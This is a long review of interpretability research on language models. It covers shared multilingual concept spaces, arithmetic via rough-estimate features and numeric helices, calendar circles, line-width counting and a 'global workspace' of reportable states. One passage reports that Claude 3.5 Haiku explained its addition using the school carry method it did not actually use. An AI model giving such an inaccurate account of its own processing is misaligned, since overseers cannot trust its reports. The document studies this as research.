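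One would expect this if the middle layers hold concepts that the lens shows as English words, since "lake" names a concept and "du" has a mostly grammatical function. So the lens results fit both Schut and colleagues' view and Wendler's. The steering experiment by Schut and colleagues is more informative because it changes what the model writes. They made steering vectors for 72 topic words, such as "animal", from sentences in each of five languages, and added them while the models completed prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language of the prompt and output.

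Schut and colleagues reason that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language would work about equally well. But English vectors could work better even if the languages share the same concepts. If a model's training data contains the word for "animal" in far more English sentences than Dutch ones, the model may represent the English word more cleanly, which would make the English vector a better estimate of the shared concept. Either way, English gives better access to these models' concepts, which matters to anyone who wants to steer them.

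Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, got a different result when they steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3. They steered with the difference between the activations for "good" and "bad", using either the English words or those in the language of the text, and concluded that both worked about equally well. But neither had much effect. In Spanish, the average sentiment score was 0.143 without steering, 0.159 after positive steering with English words and 0.175 with Spanish ones, and the scores typically varied by about 0.03 between runs. In Chinese, positive steering with Chinese words lowered the score. These effects are too small to be good evidence about which language works better.

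The pattern reversed in Baichuan 2, whose training text was mostly Chinese. When the model processed English, its middle-layer activations were closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, no language stood out, and the tokens nearest to the middle-layer activations were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet BLOOM's middle-layer activations were still more similar for English and Chinese translations of the same sentence than for unrelated sentences. A model can therefore have a representation space shared across languages that isn't centred on any one of them. The closeness of Llama's middle-layer activations to English words seems to come from its training data.

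Models that share no training text still represent sentences in slightly similar ways. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) gave three models, trained separately on English, French and Chinese, *The Little Prince* in their own languages. They learned a rotation that aligned one model's sentence vectors with another's on half of the book, then tested it on the other half. The average correlation, after they subtracted the result for untrained models, was 0.05 in the first layer and 0.15 in the later middle layers. This match is weak, but none of the three models could have produced it by translating into a common language.

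Models also seem to share more neurons across languages as they improve. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 open models from several generations on six languages, including Thai and Swahili. For each language, it identified the neurons whose removal noticeably changes a model's output on text in that language, often fewer than 1% of the total. In newer models, a larger share of these neurons mattered for all six languages, and removing a shared neuron did more damage relative to removing one that mattered only for particular languages. Among models of similar size from the same family, the proportion of shared neurons rose closely in step with scores on multilingual tests. Sharing may not have caused the better scores, since newer models also had more and better training data. But the results suggest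 that findings from Llama 2 may overstate how much today's models rely on English.

### Code, pictures and sound

Wu and colleagues found that representations of other kinds of input also come close to English words. At the commas in Python lists, Llama 2's middle-layer representations were close to the word "and". Just before a function's argument, they were often closer to a word for the argument's role than to its value. For example, Python's "range" function takes a start and an end, and the representations were close to "start" even though that word usually appeared nowhere in the program. Arithmetic expressions gave similar results in Llama 3.

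To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers took 159 places where a program called "range" with only an end point. They subtracted the output vector for "end" from the one for "start" and added the difference at layer 17. At the most effective strength, the model wrote a starting point in 67% of cases. This is strong evidence that the English-like direction affects the code.

The researchers also tested models that take in images or sound. When LLaVA, an image model, was given a patch of plain colour, the nearest token in its vocabulary was the right colour word in up to about 20% of cases. The signal was much weaker for ordinary photographs. The lens gave the nouns in a photo's caption a probability of under 5% in LLaVA and under 0.1% in a second model, Chameleon, although they still scored higher than nouns from an unrelated caption. The researchers then showed Chameleon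 two colours side by side and replaced the activations for one of them using the word vector for a third colour. At the best layer, the model correctly named both the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time. In an audio model, adding the word vector for a different animal shifted the model's answer when it was asked whether the animal in a recording was a mammal.

These states can be named in words even when they represent something other than language, such as a patch of red. But the experiments mostly covered things with short, common names, so they don't show that everything in an image reaches the shared space. The faint signal from photographs suggests that much of an image's content has no close English word.

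Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, asked whether whole patterns of reasoning have a common form across languages and notations. They wrote out 18 patterns, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", as English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, activations depended more on a text's format than on its pattern of reasoning. The similarity between two texts' activations correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with whether they shared a format, and at most 0.20 with whether they shared a pattern.

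To isolate the common part, the researchers averaged each pattern's activations over all its formats and kept the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. They then copied activations between different formats of the same pattern. Copying only those ten directions left 90 to 96% of the model's top next-token predictions unchanged, compared with 44 to 56% when they copied the whole activation. Changing only ten directions out of thousands is bound to disturb the predictions less, so this comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Two other checks add support. Copying the directions along which activations vary most left only 60 to 74% of predictions unchanged, and deleting the ten shared directions disrupted the output.

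When Yuan and Su copied whole activations from English prose, they preserved 65 to 73% of predictions for mathematics but only 16 to 22% for code. They infer that the main divide is between describing an inference and giving a procedure for it. However, copying from English to Chinese prose preserved only 27 to 50%, less than copying to mathematics, although both texts describe the inference. The measure counts the next tokens, so it probably depends partly on which script comes next. Finding ten directions that distinguish 18 patterns also doesn't show whether a model represents the steps of an argument, so these results provide little evidence about whether its reasoning is sentence-like.

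### Language information in every layer

Many of these studies describe a model whose early and late layers handle particular languages while its middle layers don't. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) challenged that division. Martins and Dunn trained a simple classifier to tell about 200 languages apart from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. It scored 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. In 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, 98 to 99% lay closer to the average for their own language than to the other two averages at the first, middle and last layers.

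This is convincing evidence that the model's middle layers carry information about language, the first sense of "linguistic" set out earlier. Martins and Dunn also conclude that language is the main thing organising the activations, but the evidence for this is weaker. The three averages came from translations of the same speeches, so they differ only in language, and even a small language component would be enough to sort the sentences. The researchers also averaged over all the tokens in each sentence. The residual stream at each token still contains that token's embedding, so some of the language information may be left over from the words themselves.

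The finding also doesn't conflict with a shared concept space, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as in Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment, a classifier can read the language while later layers use the concept. The model has to keep information about the language somewhere, because it usually has to reply in that language. The result does rule out the idea that the middle layers discard the original language.

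In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tried to find the neurons that move text into and out of the shared space. They scored each neuron in the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B by whether it pushed activations towards the average of English and another language. In the later layers, they looked for neurons that pushed activations back towards the other language. Many of these later neurons responded mainly to one language, while most of the earlier ones did not.

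Switching off the 1,000 highest-scoring early neurons, about 0.2% of the total, made it much harder to distinguish translations of the same sentence from unrelated sentences. It also made the model's answers to factual questions worse. On those it had originally answered reasonably well, its score fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch. Switching off 1,000 random neurons lowered the score by at most 0.04. The scores fell much less in Japanese (from 0.66 to 0.51) and Korean (from 0.64 to 0.58).

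Those differences don't fit the hypothesis well. Dutch and Italian are already close to English inside the model, and their sentences kept more of their similarity to English translations after the neurons were turned off. If the neurons only brought text into the shared space, we would expect turning them off to hurt Dutch and Italian least. The neurons may also have other functions in those languages. Or the model may rely less on the shared space to answer Japanese and Korean questions, since Tezuka and Inoue found that these two languages never fully merged with the others.

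### Does the language of an instruction matter?

The language of a simple request should matter less than one might fear. A word like "small" activates many of the same features in English, French and Chinese, and the model can apply the same operation to it in each language. Models still work better in some languages than in others, and they sometimes switch to English when the prompt is in another language. So it makes sense to specify the language of the reply and to test an instruction in the language people will use. Translating the instruction into English may help with a model trained mostly on English, but a poor translation can lose more of the meaning than the model would have lost by working from the original.

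The language matters in another way when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave four open models the same English questions and made them reason in one of 15 languages by starting the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". The final answers were always in English. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 15 times, and another model judged which answers were really different.

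When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, it gave about 4.3 different answers per question. The average for the other languages was 5.4, with 4.4 for Chinese and 6.2 for Hebrew. Languages whose activations were further from those of English reasoning tended to produce more variety, and mixing languages produced more still. Across the four models, an automatic quality rating out of 100 fell by only one or two points on average. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra variety comes from different associations in different languages or just from less predictable reasoning in languages the models know less well. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants a wide range of ideas. But the extra variety could be a reason to keep the reasoning language fixed when a model needs to apply a rule the same way every time.

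## What do models compute in forms unlike language?

Models represent concepts such as "book" or "small", but they also have to track quantities, dates and positions in a text. For a few tasks of this kind, researchers have worked out roughly how models do the calculation. Much of it consists of combining rough estimates or comparing positions on curves, which doesn't resemble a sentence in any language.

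### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that some features respond to approximate sizes and others to last digits. The model uses both kinds at once.

The model estimates the sum of 36 and 59 using a feature for adding something near 57, which feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. It finds the last digit using a feature for adding a number that ends in 9, which feeds one for adding a 6 to a 9, which feeds one for sums that end in 5. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the two results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method works as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

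When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model does combine the 6 with the 9, but its reply leaves out the rough estimate, and no carrying appeared among the features. The tracing doesn't capture everything the model does, so it could have missed a carry, but the model was probably just describing the method people usually describe. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add through whatever changes to its weights make its answers correct, and separately learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text.

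The table entry for 6 and 9 is active even in texts that contain no plus sign. In a list of astronomical observations, it was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

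### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, investigated how activations can hold both a number's size and its last digit. They studied three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and looked most closely at GPT-J. Its activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, there was also a direction along which the activation moved steadily as the number grew. They therefore proposed that the activation for a number a is approximately

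h(a) = C · B(a), with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

B(a) is a list of nine numbers calculated from a. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, turns this list into an activation. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, completing one turn each time a increases by T. Combining one circle with a steadily increasing value traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

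One can add two numbers by adding their angles on each dial and dropping any full turns:

| Dial (T) | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | What the sum implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 hundredths of a turn |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |

The 100 dial would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on the 10 dial and on opposite sides of the 2 dial. The 100 and 10 dials work much like the rough and last-digit features in Haiku, a different model.

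To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, the researchers gave it one sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the one their formula gives for a different number. For example, they ran it on 20 + 59, replaced the activation at "20" with the formula's activation for 36, and measured how far the score for "95", the answer to 36 + 59, rose. At the best layer, the score rose by an average of 7.21 over 100 pairs of sums, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the model's real activation. It rose by 6.13 when they kept only the nine directions along which the real activations vary most, and by 3.09 when they used a formula with nine powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the helix to add.

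The helix captures only part of what GPT-J represents about numbers. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine most variable directions raised it by 6.65. The helix also did slightly worse than those directions when the model had to divide by 5 or solve x − a = 0.

In GPT-J, attention heads first copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an output token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation in the model. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama than in GPT-J.

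### Days and months

Models also represent some calendar words in circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In both models, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

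Engels and colleagues count something as a single multi-dimensional feature only if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might. Needing two dimensions isn't enough, because any two separate features plotted against each other also fill a plane. The circles come close to meeting this definition, because knowing how far right a point on a circle is narrows down how high it is, and most points have nonzero values on both axes.

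Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced the activation at the day's name with the average over all prompts plus the point on the circle for a different day, which they calculated from cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7). In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as far as copying in the whole activation did, so the position on the circle carries most of the information about the day that the model uses. GPT-2 also has circles for both days and months but answered only 8 and 10 questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so having a circle isn't enough to do the sums.

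Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six places around a circle of months. When they copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Across many such pairs, this worked about as often as the model answers similar questions correctly by itself. They also copied sums from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases the model wrote the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never wrote a month. Before converting the sum to a month, the model distinguishes 9 from 21, though both correspond to September.

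Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons in a single layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups that respond with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not 7 or 12, which would suit days or months. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation where the prompt names the day. The circle can record that day, and later layers can convert it to a number before adding.

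The weekday circle may not really be a circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports similar shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the guess by one to two hours.

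Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring. The weekday circle is therefore a weaker example of something unlike language, because English has a word for each state and there seems to be nothing meaningful between them. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

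### Where to break a line

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict such text, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit on the line, even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines had at most 50 characters and the last one had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model correctly predicted a line break. When the next word was "tin" instead, the model continued the line.

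The model first estimates how many characters the line has so far. Several attention heads in the first layer count the tokens since the last line break, allow about four characters for each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Heads in the next layer refine the result. Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions, not a straight line, even though a linear probe can explain 98.5% of the variation in the count. Ten sparse features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, and one of them covers counts from about 35 to 55.

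A curve has advantages over a straight line. With 150 counts on one line, either the largest would need an enormous activation or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. The model can also rotate a curve to compare the count with the line width. Suppose each character is worth 2 degrees on a circle, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. An attention head that turns the count by 16 degrees lines the two up, and their match, the cosine of the angle between them, is 1. If the count is 20, the same turn brings it to 56 degrees, and the match falls to cos 44° = 0.72. This comparison wouldn't work if the count and width were stored as plain numbers, because attention would multiply them, and the product keeps growing as the line gets longer.

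Haiku has heads that do this with the real curve. Before a head applies its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths overlap by at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count overlaps almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several, each turning the curve differently, to estimate the remaining space. It stores this estimate almost at right angles to the length of the next word, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

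Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next.

They also used the mechanism to construct an illusion. Records of changes to code use "@@" as a separator, and the counting heads sometimes attend to it as they would to a line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code.

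The line count is probably the clearest of these examples because it varies over a wide range, the model rotates and compares it, and no word for it appears in the prompt or the output.

### Is arithmetic separate from language?

Arithmetic and language seem to depend on different areas of the human brain. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have used brain scans to identify areas that respond strongly when people understand sentences and hardly at all when they do sums. Some people can still calculate after a stroke has severely damaged their language. In 2024, Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson drew on such findings to argue in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communicating and that people don't need it to think.

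In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) looked for a similar division in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For language, they used ordinary text in five languages and questions whose numerical answers need no calculation, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. For arithmetic, they used short sums in digits and in words. In Gemma 2, a linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer after the embeddings. It grouped the sums in words with the sums in digits, so it can't simply have detected digits.

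The same method also separated sums in digits from sums in words with 100% accuracy, and ordinary text from the questions about numbers. Perfect separation shows that the model distinguishes many kinds of text, but does not show that it processes them with different parts. The comparison with the brain is loose for the same reason. A scan shows which tissue is active, whereas two activations can lie far apart and still pass through the same weights. Kisako and colleagues accept that damaging one ability while leaving the other intact would provide stronger evidence.

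Their results for school word problems matched the brain less closely. The classifier put these problems on the language side at every layer, and they formed their own cluster. Kisako and colleagues infer that the model handles arithmetic in different regions depending on the format of the task. But the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B work both on "6+8=" and on questions about months written in plain English. Both findings can be true if most of an activation reflects the kind of text and a small part carries the numbers to shared components. So there is good evidence for specialised arithmetic neurons in one model, but not for separate language and arithmetic areas like the brain's.

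### Describing, reporting and instructing

Researchers have explained all of these mechanisms in English. If "add the angles on each dial" describes what GPT-J does, it may seem odd to call the computation unlike language.

Researchers can name the mechanisms, at least in outline, but we can infer little about their form from that. People can describe a coastline in words too, and it still isn't a text. A full description of GPT-J's helix would have to include the matrix C, which has nearly 37,000 entries. Someone could read them all out, but the model multiplies vectors rather than working from such a description, which exists only in the researchers' paper.

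A follower of Fodor could object more convincingly that a curve could serve as a symbol in an inner language if the rest of the system treated it as one. Llama 3.1 8B's representation of the sum 14 behaves rather like a symbol, because researchers can move it from one task to another and the model uses it correctly in both. Geometry and symbols are therefore compatible, and the addition experiments give Fodor's view some support. The line count fits his view less well, because the heads still respond partially when a count only nearly matches a width. Neither case shows the model binding parts to roles, as a sentence requires.

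A model may be unable to describe a mechanism it uses, even when people can. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 + 59 described the method taught in school, although researchers could name the features it had used. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives line length as an example of low-level bookkeeping and concludes that models can report only a small part of what they process.

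An instruction can change the numbers that go into a calculation or what the model does with the result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", for example, Haiku's features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but other features detect that a step remains and use the 9 to reach 27. The wording can also determine whether a model finds a workable method. The models that could often work out three days from Friday almost always failed on "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which is the same problem in mathematical notation. Telling a model to carry the one may make it write out the school method, which may well help with long sums. But the weights stay the same, so the model probably still does each small addition with features like the table entry for 6 and 9.

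Text can also change a mechanism without describing it, as when the characters "@@" disrupted line counting. Someone who wants lines of 50 characters may do better to show the model a few lines of that length than to explain how to count, since Haiku could infer the width of a text by its third line. A short program that wraps the text would be more reliable than either.

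## Which of its internal states can a model put into words?

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the rough estimate it had used. Models can report other things they compute, such as the sport they have just picked when told to think of one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is probably the most thorough attempt so far to find out what distinguishes the computations a model can report from those it can't. It argues that much of a model's silent reasoning depends on the small part of its activations that it can report. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

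The title refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. On this theory, many specialised processes run side by side in the brain, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on the theory, see several close similarities between Anthropic's findings and the human workspace. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether models experience anything.

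### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another vector changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers computed Jacobians from the activation at one position, h(t), to the final layer's activation at the same position or a later one, h_final(t′). They did this for 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the results:

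J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all passages, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, they then compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is the lens vector for one token, the direction that on average makes the model readier to say that token.

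Averaging matters because the same change can have different effects in different contexts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Raising the first by 1 raises the score for "lemon" by 1 in every context. Raising the second by 1 raises the score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. The average effects are 1 and 0, so the lens vector for "lemon" is (1, 0). The second coordinate has a larger effect in any one context, but averaging removes it because the direction of the effect varies between contexts.

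An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, and it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a prompt that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens is better at showing intermediate steps, though it predicts the next word less accurately.

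### What counts as the workspace

A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so lens vectors can usually add up to any activation. The researchers therefore limit how many may contribute. They define the workspace, which they call the J-space, as the set of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. In the superposition example, where three directions lie 120 degrees apart, sums of two directions cover the whole plane, but a limit of one leaves only three rays. Most activations lie outside the workspace, so the researchers split each one into the nearest point in the workspace and a remainder.

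The lens gives sensible words only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Its lists are mostly noise in earlier layers and show the next token in later ones.

### Changing what the model reports

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then ran the prompt again, but this time they measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors each activation contained and swapped the two amounts. They left the part of each activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

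This isn't very surprising, because lens vectors are by definition directions that push a model towards particular words. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with vectors made without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answers a prompt such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The workspace part of such a vector typically held only 6 to 7% of its variance, so they rescaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping the workspace part then put the target among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%, and in none when they also stopped it from altering the workspace in later layers.

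A model may therefore represent a good deal about soccer but be able to use only a small part of that representation when it reports. Part of this gap follows from how the researchers define the workspace, which they build from directions that affect output. Experiments on reasoning are more informative, because the definition doesn't require a model to reason with those same directions.

### Reasoning with unspoken words

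Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

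Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who steered the Othello network, considers a simpler explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could combine a general sense of Frenchness with the fact that the answer is a capital, without first thinking of France. Swapping "France" would then change the answer just because its vector overlaps with the one for "Paris". If so, swapping the answer should work equally well at the same layers. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda and two colleagues tried the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects their questions were too easy,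 so it is unclear whether Qwen reasons in two steps here.

The researchers also made vectors for the unspoken step without the lens, using prompts that hint at it in different ways. The workspace part of these vectors held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the workspace fixed. The answer therefore depends mainly on the workspace part, even though most of what Sonnet 4.5 represents about the unspoken step lies outside it.

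Models also use the workspace to plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 ended its own line with "the coming fight", and the lens had shown "fight" before the line began. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the workspace changed the ending to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model must have chosen it to suit the rhyme.

Another test used a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "小" (small). The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, "大". Replacing the lens vectors for those English words with the ones for "long" and "longer" made the model write "长" (long). This is better evidence than the logit lens gave for Llama 2, because changing the English vectors changed the Chinese answer. But "big" may still be only the nearest word to a concept the two languages share.

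A shared workspace is only useful if many different computations can read it. To test this, the researchers made the same swap from "France" to "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, among others. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. Models may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens vector for a number word may poorly match how they represent the number. The helix in GPT-J makes either explanation plausible.

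### Using information without reporting it

Many tasks don't depend on the workspace, even when it contains the relevant information. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the accompanying question.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
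| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The swap nearly always changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or infer something else from it, but had little effect when it had to continue the passage or spot the foreign sentence. The model clearly has another representation of Spanish, which it uses to write the language. The lens should also be interpreted with caution, because a word can appear there during a task that doesn't use it.

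The researchers found a similar split with the line lengths that Haiku tracks along a curve. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with a fixed line width and made a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties. When the model only had to continue a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, though the model never wrote a number. The count entered the workspace only when the model had to report it or do something unusual with it.

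The researchers call tasks that don't need the workspace "automatic", and they can only tell which tasks these are by testing them. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre hinted at France, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the lens vector for France from the earlier workspace layers barely affected how well the model named France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently needed the vector in those layers to avoid saying "France", but not to say it.

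### How much the workspace holds

To measure capacity, the researchers rebuilt activations from more and more lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. Typically, about 25 vectors were active at once. Together they explained at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would.

Those 25 can be related words rather than separate ideas. After the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many reached the lens's top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read so far were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared once the model had read the first few, so it was evidently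 representing the category rather than remembering each item. When the list changed category, the old category's words disappeared from the workspace within a few items.

These workspace limits apply to what a model holds at one position. Attention can fetch information from any earlier position, so a later question can bring back a word that has left the workspace. Some kinds of content compete more than others. Sonnet 4.5 held citrus fruits and farm animals at the same position about as often as chance would predict, but it held a concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem together in only 9% of cases, against an expected 29%.

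### What a model can do without it

The researchers next removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They spared words that the model was about to say, so that the removal wouldn't just block its answer. Sonnet 4.5 still did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging grammar and finding an answer in a passage. It fell well below Haiku 4.5's normal level on several other tasks, including analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. With the strongest version of the removal, its score on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

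The results suggest that a model needs the workspace more to produce something that depends on an unstated idea than to choose between options it is given. The damaged model still wrote fluently on ordinary text, but it sometimes missed the context. For example, it might fail to work out the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name and produce a more common continuation instead.

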